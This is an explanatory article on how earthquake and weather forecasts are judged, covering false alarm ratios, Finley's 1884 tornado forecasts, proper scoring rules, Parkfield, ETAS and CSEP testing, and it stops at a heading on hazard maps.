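A shortcut is to compare how often the sign appears before earthquakes and in ordinary weeks. It is 16 times as common before earthquakes (80% against 5%), so seeing it multiplies the odds of an earthquake by 16, from 1:999 to 16:999. A probability gain of nearly 16 would be a major advance for earthquake science, but the chance would still be only about 1.6%. If the chance before seeing the sign were 10%, the same sign would raise it to 64%.

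Even if the sign appeared before every earthquake, the chance of an earthquake after an alarm would still be only 2%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. Half the alarms would be right if the sign appeared in only about 0.08% of ordinary weeks, or once in 24 years. A researcher who studies only the weeks before earthquakes can measure the 80% detection rate but not the 5% false alarm rate, which matters more.

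The 80% is also generous. Scientific American's *We May Never Predict Earthquakes, but We Can Make Them Less Deadly* reports that only about 1 in 20 damaging earthquakes has foreshocks, which is lower than Wyss's 10% to 30% for large earthquakes.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each forecast stated whether conditions in a district were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, put the results for March to May into one table:

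| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published his results, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

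Finley's hit rate and false alarm ratio are more informative because they leave out the 2,680 easy cases in which he correctly forecast no tornado. He forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one occurred, a hit rate of 55%. No tornado followed 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts, a false alarm ratio of 72%. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have a hit rate of zero.

The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of quiet occasions on which the forecaster raised an alarm. Finley's false alarm rate was 72 out of 2,752, or 2.6%. In the earthquake example, the false alarm rate is 5% and the false alarm ratio is 98%, so someone promoting the sign could accurately quote 5% and a critic could accurately quote 98%.

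Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado occurred on 1.8% of all occasions but on 28% of those when he forecast one, a probability gain of about 15, which is close to that of the imaginary earthquake sign. His alarms were right much more often than the sign's because tornadoes in his districts were about 18 times as common, per occasion, as the earthquakes in the example.

A skill score measures how much better a forecast does than a simple reference. One fair reference is a forecaster who issues as many tornado forecasts as Finley, but at random. That forecaster would be right about 2,656 times and wrong about 147 times. Finley was right 52 more times, so he removed 52 of the 147 errors, for a score of about 0.36. By the same method, always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero.

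Finley's contemporaries proposed other scores. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate and got 0.52. Gilbert ignored the correct "no tornado" forecasts, allowed for lucky hits and got 0.22. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated the 0.36 but, according to Murphy, did not claim it had any scientific value. He thought it senseless to average successes in two such different kinds of forecast.

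The scores differ because they weight false alarms differently. Suppose Finley had issued 200 more tornado forecasts, and ten of them had been right. His hit rate would rise to 75% and his false alarm ratio to 87%. Peirce's score would rise from 0.52 to 0.65, but the score of 0.36 would fall to 0.19. Whether the extra warnings would be an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed tornado, and the table doesn't contain that information.

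Even experts can misread such figures. In Finley's 1884 forecasts, the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a "tornado" forecast as after a "no tornado" forecast. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, misinterprets the 45 as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, which were actually 28 to 72.

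### The forecaster's dilemma

People check forecasts after disasters but rarely after quiet days. Counting only the 51 occasions with a tornado, Finley was right 55% of the time, and someone who always forecast a tornado would have been right 100% of the time.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that this problem remains even when one forecaster is as good as possible. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a knowable part and a larger unknowable part. The "perfect" forecaster stated the knowable part. The "unconditional" forecaster gave the long-run average every time. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 to the knowable part, a large exaggeration given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1.

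| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best when only extreme outcomes were counted. Most of the highest outcomes occurred when the unknowable part happened to be large, so an honest forecast was usually too low for them. Forecasters therefore have to choose between being honest, which makes them look bad after disasters, and exaggerating, which makes them look wise.

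Lerch and colleagues also found that the problem depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the predictable part of the outcome was large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best even on the extremes. Judging forecasts after the event is therefore most misleading for earthquakes, which are much less predictable than next week's weather.

Loveday and Hertneky (2025) note in *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* that some recent evaluations of machine-learning weather models still contain this mistake. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim that physics-based models forecast record heat better than machine-learning models. Earlier studies had compared a single run of a physics-based model with machine-learning models trained to give the average of the possible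 outcomes. An average is lower than the most extreme possibilities, so scoring only the records favours the single run, even if the average contains more information.

When Wessel and colleagues compared probability forecasts instead, and scored every occasion in 2022, two machine-learning models beat the European physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, their scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better. The margin depended on which temperature dataset was used to check the forecasts. One standard dataset had about 623,000 records that year and another about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. On the dataset less favourable to machine learning, the physics-based ensemble was better at some hours. Checked against observations from 5,778 weather stations, the machine-learning models again scored better, by 7% to 10% at three days. These results cover one year and one kind of extreme,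 so they may not apply to hurricanes.

### Scores that reward honesty

Forecasters can avoid the dilemma by scoring every forecast, including those for quiet days, with a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe. One example is the logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. A forecaster who said 10% scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't, and lower totals are better.

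Suppose the true chance is 10% on each of 100 occasions, and the event happens on ten of them. The totals for four forecasters, each of whom states the same probability every time, are:

| Stated probability | Penalty over all 100 occasions | Penalty over the 10 events only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.0 | 46.1 |
| 10% | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 414.6 | 0.1 |

Over all 100 occasions, the honest 10% wins. Over the ten events alone, the 99% forecaster looks almost infallible.

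Another proper rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the logarithmic score for a true probability of 0.1%, about what seismologists had estimated for an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0% can expect to beat one who says 0.3%, because 0% is closer to 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the earthquake happens.

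The logarithmic score is the better choice when false reassurance could kill people. However, a few unexpected events can dominate the total, so a forecaster who is good everywhere else can lose a competition because of one earthquake. The remedy is never to forecast a probability of zero, which is sound advice for earthquake forecasters anyway.

Seismologists have sometimes used scoring rules that are not proper. In one, modelled on a betting pool, forecasters bet against one another, with their probabilities as the stakes. Serafini and colleagues proved that with three or more forecasters, one of them could expect a better score than the true probability would get by forecasting too low when most of the others were too high, or the reverse.

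Proper scoring rules can still put extra weight on extremes. A tester interested in temperatures above 40°C can score the forecast chance of passing 40°C on every day and ignore how well the forecaster distinguishes 15°C from 20°C. The forecaster is then still penalized for predicting a heatwave on a mild day, which would not happen if the tester scored only the days that turned out hot. Loveday and Hertneky cite an earlier comparison in which human meteorologists and automatic forecasts had similar errors overall, but the meteorologists did better at extreme temperatures under this kind of weighting.

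### How long a test takes

A proper score does not help much when events are very rare. Suppose one town has damaging shaking at an average rate of 1% a year and another at 2% a year. The chance of no damaging shaking in 50 years is 0.61 for the first town and 0.37 for the second. Fifty quiet years would therefore favour the lower rate by only about 1.65 to 1. It would take 300 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1, and even at the lower rate there is only a 5% chance of that happening.

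Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008), in *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, calculated how long a site's record must be to measure how often strong shaking occurs there. If events occur independently at a constant rate, the typical relative error in the estimated rate is 1/√N, where N is the number of events in the record, so reducing the error to 20% takes 25 events. Building codes commonly use shaking with a return period of 475 years, which has a 10% chance of occurring in 50 years. Recording 25 such events would take about 12,000 years.

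The oldest networks of instruments date from the twentieth century. El Centro in California has had an instrument since 1934, but Beauval and colleagues could estimate rates of shaking there to within 30% only up to about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, well below the shaking that worries engineers most.

Testers can shorten the wait by combining sites. About 800 sites with 15 years of records each provide 12,000 years of records in total. However, one large earthquake shakes many sites at once, so their records are not independent. Sites also differ, because soft ground can make one shake harder than its neighbours.

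Combining many small areas may also provide too little data to tell two forecasts apart. Serafini and colleagues considered a map of 10,000 cells, with one forecaster giving each cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and another giving it a third of that. The first forecaster would expect 10 cells with earthquakes and the second 3.3. By either the Brier or the logarithmic score, the data would clearly favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had earthquakes. Even if the higher forecast were exactly right, the chance of that would be only about one in five, so a test would probably miss a threefold difference.

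Finley's critics, by contrast, had 2,803 forecasts and 51 tornado occasions to work with after three months.

### When to act on a small probability

A 1.6% chance of an earthquake is worth acting on for some purposes and not for others. The standard way to decide is the cost-loss rule. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of precautions, and L the loss they would prevent if the event happened. Someone who acts pays C whether or not the event happens, while someone who does nothing has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

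When the chance of an event is 1.6%, a precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss at least 63 times its cost. A hospital that could prevent $1 million of damage by spending $10,000 to move fragile equipment to the floor should do so, because the loss is 100 times the cost. A factory that would lose $2 million by closing for the week to prevent $50 million of damage should stay open, because the loss is only 25 times the cost.

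The hospital should act on each alarm even though 98 in 100 will be false. Over 1,000 weeks it would respond to about 51 alarms, at a cost of $510,000, and on average prevent $800,000 of damage. A warning system can therefore be worth using despite a high false alarm ratio. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, treat Aesop's fable as a problem of this kind, in which villagers who run to help lose mainly the work they could have done instead. If the flock was worth enough, the villagers should have kept coming, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate their rationality.

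Forecasts are useful only to people whose decisions they can change. The chance of an earthquake is about 0.02% when the sign is absent and 1.6% when it is present, so anyone whose ratio is below 0.02% should take precautions every week, and anyone whose ratio is above 1.6% should never take them. Finley's forecasts would have been useful to more people, because the chance of a tornado was 0.9% after a "no tornado" forecast and 28% after a "tornado" forecast.

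Peirce's score equals the value of the forecasts to a user whose cost-loss ratio is the same as the base rate, according to CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*. For a user with a ratio of 1.8%, Finley's forecasts would have saved 52% as much as perfect ones. Other users would have gained less. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* says the army ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because it believed predictions would eventually do more harm than tornadoes. This was a cost-loss argument that treated the whole country as one user.

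Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, uses the rule to show how the benefit of a forecast varies between users, but acknowledges that it has obvious limitations. It allows only two choices, acting or not acting, whereas people can check their emergency kits without leaving town. It requires lives and money to be measured in the same units. It also concerns average costs over many decisions, so a family that could not survive one large loss may sensibly act at a lower probability than the rule suggests. A government's tenth false alarm may also do more harm than its first if people stop listening, and the rule does not predict whether they will.

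The rule also needs a trustworthy probability, which is hard to get for rare events. Ordinary weeks are plentiful, so seismologists could soon measure how often the sign appears in them. But they would have to estimate the 80% from past earthquakes, and a century of records would contain about five. If the sign had appeared before four of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. The chance of an earthquake after the sign would then be between 0.6% and 2%. Since the hospital should act above 1%, it could not tell whether to move its equipment.

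## Earthquake precursors and forecasts tested in advance

Most of the evidence for earthquake precursors, which are changes that come before an earthquake and might give warning of it, comes from searching old records. Researchers doing this already know which weeks to look at, and can easily overlook false alarms. Prospective tests guard against this by requiring forecasters to fix and record a forecast before the events used to judge it.

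### Haicheng and Tangshan

After destructive earthquakes at Xingtai in 1966, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told the country's most senior geologist to set up a programme to predict earthquakes and warn the public. At its peak the programme had 35,000 amateur groups in schools, factories and public buildings, according to *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020). Amateurs and professionals measured water levels, radon in wells and electric currents in the ground. People also watched for muddy well water and strange behaviour in animals.

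In June 1974, officials predicted an earthquake within one to two years, partly because the land near the Bohai Sea, in north-eastern China, had shifted in height. A magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck the region on 22 December. The provincial Earthquake Office then predicted another of magnitude 5 by 5 January, but it never came, and the false alarm kept 600 workers away from an oil field, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. Early in February, small earthquakes began around the city of Haicheng. Instruments had recorded 33 of them by 3 February, and a magnitude 5.1 earthquake followed on the morning of the 4th. The main earthquake, of magnitude 7.3, struck at 7:36 that evening.

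Local officials ordered the evacuations, and only in some places. Cao Xianqing, a former army officer who headed the Earthquake Office in Yingkou County, next to Haicheng, had already organised a rescue team, winter clothing and 25 tonnes of baked food. Elsewhere many people left their homes without an order because the morning's earthquake had frightened them. A projectionist in one Yingkou village showed films outdoors to draw people out of their houses.

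The Chinese government announced that it had predicted the earthquake. In 2006 the seismologist Kelin Wang and colleagues reconstructed what had happened from formerly classified documents and interviews. *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), a post on the geology blog Highly Allochthonous, reports their finding that officials had made no short-term prediction, meaning one for the next few months. Some had made "imminent" predictions, based on the growing number of foreshocks in the last 24 hours. These gave the right place but no time, and too small a magnitude. Wang's team called the process "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck".

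The earthquake killed 2,041 people in a region of about a million. Evacuation saved lives, but so did the timber-framed houses and the time of day, since the most dangerous buildings were schools, offices and shops, which had emptied for the evening. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Foreshocks of the 2016 MS5.1 Yunlong earthquake in Western Yunnan, China*, still describe Haicheng as the only major earthquake known to have been predicted. The warning was given beforehand, but it lacked two of the three elements of a prediction. The record should also include the December false alarm, when officials wrongly took a moderate earthquake as a sign of another.

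The earthquake that struck Tangshan, about 450 kilometres away, on 28 July 1976 had no foreshocks. It was about magnitude 7.8, hit at 3:42 a.m., when most people were asleep indoors, and killed about 242,000 by the official count. Amateur observers there had reported some unusual measurements, but the national Earthquake Administration was not focusing on the area.

Sornette and his co-authors counted 58 anomalies before the Haicheng earthquake and 159 before Tangshan, using a list that the Chinese scientist Jian-zhong Zheng published in 1981. In both cases, about two-thirds fell in the final year. Before Tangshan, the yearly counts rose from 8 to 15 to 25 to 102. The researchers fitted an accelerating curve to these counts and concluded that such a method might have given a few days' notice.

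The list is weak evidence for that. Zheng compiled it after both earthquakes, published no graphs that would let others check his choices, and included electric current readings only from stations that showed something unusual. A later official map showed 41 stations measuring electric currents, 15 of which had noticed nothing unusual. An unusually dry spell before the Tangshan earthquake would also have lowered well water and raised radon levels. Two earthquakes cannot show how often anomalies multiply and then die away without an earthquake, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that they would need data from more earthquakes to describe ordinary conditions.

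The list would have helped even less in locating the earthquake. The stress anomalies clustered more around Beijing than around Tangshan, some late radon anomalies appeared more than 400 kilometres from the eventual epicentre, and the gravity and magnetic anomalies tended to move further from it as the date of the earthquake approached. An alarm based on the total count would have had to cover Beijing, Tianjin and Tangshan together.

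### The Parkfield experiment

The best-known earthquake prediction recorded in advance was for Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck it in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The last two appeared to begin at the same point, and each came 17 minutes after a foreshock. The two foreshocks left very similar traces on the same type of seismograph.

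In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh estimated that such earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, every 22 years on average, give or take 3, and put the chance of another before 1993 at 95%. A national and a Californian expert council accepted this forecast, and the USGS and the state each paid a million dollars to start an experiment there, according to Roeloffs and Langbein's *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994).

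The recurrence argument was weaker than 95% suggests, because the 3 years is the uncertainty in the *average* interval. The five intervals were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, with a standard deviation of about 7. A predictive interval, the range meant to contain the next interval, has to allow for that scatter and for the difficulty of estimating it from five intervals. By the usual formula, the 95% range is almost zero to 44 years, so the next earthquake could have come at any time up to about 2010.

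By 1992, researchers had 21 networks of instruments near Parkfield to detect changes before an earthquake, and six of these had clear thresholds for an alert. At the highest alert level, the scientists would tell California's emergency office that there was a 37% chance of the expected magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake set off that alert in October 1992, but the expected earthquake did not follow. It still had not happened when the prediction window closed on 31 December 1992. Meanwhile, two earthquakes of about magnitude 7 had struck near large populations elsewhere in California, where there were fewer instruments.

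The magnitude 6.0 Parkfield earthquake struck on 28 September 2004. It broke the expected section of the fault, but nearly twelve years after the forecast deadline. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that instruments measuring well water, strain in the rock, and electric and magnetic fields had recorded nothing statistically significant beforehand. There was no magnitude 5 foreshock either. The patch where the rupture began was probably less than 30 metres across.

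Two simple physical rules also failed at Parkfield. Under the first, the next earthquake comes once the fault has regained the strain that the last one released, but the fault had regained that strain long before the 2004 earthquake. Under the second, a longer wait brings a larger earthquake, but the 2004 earthquake had a magnitude of only 6.0 after 38 years, the longest gap on record there.

The instruments detected no precursor to the 2004 earthquake, but that does not prove there was none. The 1992 earthquake involved about 20 centimetres of slip over one square kilometre, 10 kilometres down, and only the strain meters registered the permanent shift in the rock. According to Roeloffs and Langbein, the strain meters would have missed the same slip if it had taken two or three days. A small, slow slip might therefore have preceded the 2004 earthquake undetected, even on the most heavily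 instrumented stretch of fault in the world.

A successful prediction would not have proved much either. Jackson and Kagan argued in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the prediction was too vague in several respects, and that an earthquake matching its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance.

### Two hours of slip before large earthquakes

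If faults creep before they break, as the preslip account holds, the creep before any one earthquake may be too faint to see. Adding together measurements from many earthquakes might still reveal it. Bletery and Nocquet did this in a 2023 study in *Science*, and they explain their method in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024). They used 3,026 GPS records from stations within 500 kilometres of 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. Each record gave a station's position every five minutes during the 48 hours before the earthquake.

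For each station, they calculated which way the ground would move if the fault began to slip at the point where the earthquake later started. They then multiplied the recorded movement by the expected movement, so the result was positive if the station had moved in the expected direction and negative if it had moved the opposite way. They gave noisy stations less weight and added up the results, a procedure called stacking. The total stayed near zero for most of the 48 hours and rose in the last two hours. They interpreted this rise as a sign that faults slip faster and faster before large earthquakes.

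Stacking works because random errors partly cancel. If the errors at 3,026 stations were independent, a real signal would stand out about 55 times (the square root of 3,026) more clearly in the stack than at a typical station. But GPS stations in the same network share errors, such as those from slightly wrong satellite orbits or atmospheric delays. If all the stations near an earthquake drift together, they amount to little more than one measurement, and the stack contains closer to 90 independent measurements than 3,000. Even 90 is an overestimate, since three earthquakes account for 39% of the weight and the signal is much weaker without them.

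Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, who write the website *Earthquake Insights*, repeated the analysis after removing the error shared by most stations in each network. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, the two-hour rise disappeared. Bletery and Nocquet later confirmed this with the 31 earthquakes that had enough distant stations to estimate the shared error. They also found that stacking the shared error alone produced a similar rise.

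Their defence was that the correction might erase real slip. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the day before, and the correction removed that signal too. With noise from other periods, however, the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see, so this defence depends heavily on the choice of noise. They also argued that noise would produce such a rise well under 1% of the time, and that the signal was strongest at the earthquakes' true locations and close to the true direction of slip.

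A false signal can pass tests like these. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, applied the same method to the February 2023 magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. The stack of 24 stations rose over the last few hours, apparently showing as much slip as a magnitude 7.0 earthquake. The rise was far larger than any before 192 randomly chosen times, was strongest at the true starting point, and remained after they removed the shared error. But it came from the standard processing, which calculates positions one day at a time and leaves a jump at midnight Universal Time, shortly before the earthquake struck at 1:17 a.m. When they processed the 48 hours as one continuous record, the signal disappeared.

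That flaw could have affected only the earthquakes that struck shortly after midnight, so it does not explain the whole stack. Shared noise is still the most likely explanation for the rise, although nobody has ruled out a weak real signal. Even a real signal would not yet be a prediction method, because detecting it required combining data from 90 earthquakes whose times and places were already known.

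### Forecasting with ETAS

The most reliable sign that an earthquake may be coming is another earthquake. The ETAS model, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, turns this into a probability. It gives the rate of earthquakes at any moment as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

The sum runs over every earthquake so far. The background rate μ covers earthquakes that slow plate movement causes directly. The productivity κ(m) = A e^(α(m − m₀)) is the average number of aftershocks that an earthquake of magnitude m sets off directly, where m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. The last part, g(t) = ((p − 1)/c)(1 + t/c)^(−p), describes how quickly these aftershocks die away. It is high in the first minutes, then falls ever more slowly. Magnitudes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, regardless of earlier earthquakes.

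The following values are illustrative, but not far from what seismologists find in active regions.

| Part of the model | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| m₀ | 3 | The catalogue lists magnitude 3 and above |
| μ | 50 a year | Background earthquakes |
| A | 0.1 | A magnitude 3 earthquake directly sets off one other in ten cases |
| α | 1.84 | Each step up in magnitude means 6.3 times as many aftershocks |
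| c and p | 0.01 days and 1.2 | 60% of direct aftershocks come on the first day and 73% in the first week |

Suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake has just occurred, and city officials want to know the chance of an aftershock of magnitude 6 or larger in the next week. The earthquake sets off 0.1 × 6.3⁴, or about 158, direct aftershocks, about 116 of them in the first week. If b is 1, one in a thousand of these will reach magnitude 6, so the expected number that large is 0.116. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.116), or 11%.

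With these values, an earthquake directly triggers 0.5 others on average. Those aftershocks can trigger their own, which raises the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within the week to about 16%. The region averages 100 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year, so the base rate for magnitude 6 or more is about 0.19% a week, and the probability gain is more than 80. A month later, the chance for the following week has fallen below 1%.

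The same calculation gives a chance of just under 2% that an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will follow within the week, which would make the first one a foreshock. Like the cascade account, ETAS treats foreshocks as ordinary earthquakes.

### Foreshocks and b-values

Researchers debate whether foreshocks contain more information than ETAS already uses. Those who think they do point out that the earthquakes at Haicheng in 1975, İzmit in Turkey in 1999 and Tohoku in Japan in 2011 all followed pronounced foreshock activity. According to physical models, such foreshocks could come from slow slip, growing damage in the rock or the movement of fluids. Several studies have also found more foreshocks than ETAS simulations produce.

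Zhuang and Sornette review these studies and think most of the excess comes from how researchers set up the comparison. If they fit ETAS to a quiet period, for example, the estimated clustering is weak and the model simulates too few foreshocks. Catalogues also miss many small earthquakes just after a large one, which distorts the fit. They conclude that ETAS can account for most foreshock behaviour. Foreshocks may still contain additional information in particular cases, but nobody has yet used it to make forecasts that consistently do better.

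The argument over b-values is similar. A lower b means a larger share of earthquakes are big, and seismologists often find low values on stressed or locked parts of faults. Some case studies found that b fell before a large earthquake and rose during the aftershocks. In 2019 Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer proposed using a sharp drop in b to tell foreshocks from ordinary aftershocks while a sequence is under way. If b fell from 1 to 0.8, the share of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or greater that reach magnitude 7 would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250.

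Such a drop is hard to detect because b is hard to measure precisely. With 50 earthquakes, the typical error is about 14%, so an estimate of 0.86 can easily come from a region where b is 1. Missing small earthquakes cause a larger problem, because the recorded ones then look bigger on average. Small earthquakes are missed most in the hours after a strong one, when people would want to know whether a larger one is coming. Anna Maria Lombardi's 2024 analysis of Italian earthquakes found no significant changes in b after allowing for these uncertainties. Zhuang and Sornette regard many past claims as poorly supported and want forecasters to test b-values prospectively.

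### The Collaboratory's tests

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers, runs such tests under common rules. It grew out of RELM, a contest between forecasts for California that began in 2006. Research groups submit a model or a finished forecast. The forecast must state how many earthquakes of each size to expect in each cell of a map over a fixed period, such as a day or several years, and the group cannot change it once the period starts. Some models instead produce thousands of simulated futures. *EarthquakeNPP* uses a version of the daily test for machine-learning models in which each model simulates the next 24 hours 10,000 times.

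*The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) describes two stages of scoring in the software that CSEP researchers use. In the first, testers check whether a forecast is consistent with what happened, using separate tests for the number of earthquakes, their locations, their magnitudes and the overall likelihood of the outcome. Suppose a model forecast 10 earthquakes and 20 occurred. If earthquakes were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%, and the model would fail. But one large aftershock sequence can easily double a year's count, so testers can use a distribution with a wider spread, which is fairer to a model with the correct long-run rate.

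In the second stage, testers compare models with proper scores, mainly the logarithmic score. They usually report the information gain per earthquake, which is the average difference between two models' logarithmic scores. A gain of 0.5 means that the better model assigned, on average, about 1.65 times as much probability as the other model to the earthquakes that occurred.

The best models in RELM and CSEP have almost always been variants of ETAS that combine triggering with a map of where earthquakes usually happen, according to Zhuang and Sornette. Both parts are based on records of past earthquakes. No one has consistently shown that other signs, such as radon or electric currents, improve a forecast.

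Prospective tests are slow, so researchers also run pseudo-prospective ones. They pick a past date, give the model only data from before it, and score its forecast against the earthquakes that followed. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) sets up such a test. It gives 25 years of results without a 25-year wait, but the people who build the models already know which earthquakes happened and may choose settings that fit them. They may also use corrected catalogues that forecasters would not have had at the time.

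### How much is there to predict?

Ranking models shows which is best, but not how good the best possible model could be. In July 2026 Zhuang and Sornette proposed measuring this limit with entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has the highest entropy of any coin, 0.693 on the scale they use. A coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.562. The difference, 0.131, is the second coin's predictability.

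For earthquakes, the equivalent of the fair coin is a process that produces them at random times at a constant average rate. The predictability of real earthquakes is how much less uncertain they are than that process. Suppose a region averages one small earthquake a week, but the true rate is 0.5 a week in nine weeks out of ten and 5.5 in the other, when an aftershock sequence is under way. A forecaster who always knew the true rate would gain an average of 0.63 nats of information per earthquake over one who knew only the average rate, and would typically give each earthquake about 1.9 times as much probability. Stronger clustering makes the gain larger.

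The total consists of what ETAS already captures, what a new model adds, and what no model has captured yet. Testers can estimate the first two, but the third is unknown because nobody knows the true process. There is indirect evidence of it when a model forecasts real earthquakes better than it forecasts earthquakes simulated from its own equations, because the real ones must then have some structure that the model lacks.

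Zhuang and Sornette conclude that the time and place of earthquakes are partly predictable, but their magnitude hardly at all. They present this in a chart they call schematic and deliberately conservative, so it is their judgement as specialists rather than a measurement. The CSEP results support their conclusion about time and place.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger earthquakes tend to trigger larger ones. Versions of ETAS that include this link have beaten the standard model in pseudo-prospective tests. But Giuseppe Petrillo and Zhuang found that the apparent link in an Italian sequence disappeared when they used only earthquakes large enough for the catalogue to be complete. Instruments miss small earthquakes after a big one, which makes large ones appear to cluster in the records. Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether one of the studies supporting a link handled this problem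 carefully enough, but they agree that a strong, useful link is unlikely and that a subtle one remains possible.

For anyone who needs a warning, the most important of the three questions is whether an earthquake's magnitude depends on what came before it. If it doesn't, a forecaster can say that the next week will probably have many earthquakes, but the chance that any one of them is very large stays the same.

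### Machine learning against ETAS

ETAS has a fixed form and few parameters, so a neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns, might find structure that ETAS misses. Tests so far show little sign of a dependable gain. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) compared five neural models with ETAS on Californian earthquakes and found that none did better. Only two of the five could generate simulated earthquakes fast enough for the CSEP tests. The comparison used historical data, so it was not prospective.

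The setup of a comparison can also make a neural network look better than it is. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) tests neural networks and ETAS on weekly earthquake counts, again using past data, and lists the pitfalls the researchers ran into.

One was the choice of ETAS model. Plain ETAS underestimated the chance of unusually high counts by a factor of 8.3 when the smallest magnitude in the data was 4.5, and by a factor of 2.8 when it was 3.0. With one extra parameter, which lets the counts vary more widely, ETAS passed the test on high counts. A neural network that outperforms plain ETAS may therefore be outperforming a weak baseline. The researchers also found that they had at first fitted ETAS to a different version of the catalogue from the one they used for the comparison.

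*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) builds known earthquake laws into a neural network and converts the ETAS forecasts so that both models are tested on the same target, earthquakes of magnitude 3.0 or more. This test also used an existing catalogue.

*EPBench* (2025) gives a much less favourable picture of ETAS. It used past earthquakes to score models on the alarms they raised. ETAS had a false alarm figure of 90%, while the neural networks had far fewer false alarms but caught few of the earthquakes. *EPBench* treats the 90% as a severe limit on the usefulness of ETAS. But ETAS produces probabilities, and somebody has to choose the level that counts as an alarm. If that level is around 10%, even a perfectly calibrated forecast will be followed by no earthquake about nine times out of ten.

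Studies using neural networks have also not settled whether an earthquake's magnitude depends on the earthquakes before it. Zhuang and Sornette describe two from 2026. One found no link after allowing for small earthquakes missing from the data, and the other found that magnitudes do depend on past earthquakes.

None of these comparisons tested forecasts made before the earthquakes happened. Entering the networks in CSEP would take little work, and a year of daily forecasts in an active region would cover enough magnitude 3 earthquakes to detect a substantial gain. The same region might wait a century for a magnitude 7 earthquake, however, so a network that forecast small earthquakes well would still be untested on large, deadly ones.

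## How hazard maps are made and how they have been tested

Finding out which model best forecasts magnitude 7 earthquakes could take a century. An engineer designing a school needs to know now how strongly the ground at the site may shake during the building's life, whichever fault causes it. Hazard maps provide this estimate. Seismologists make nearly all of them using probabilistic seismic hazard assessment, a method the American engineer Allin Cornell set out in 1968.

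### From faults to a map

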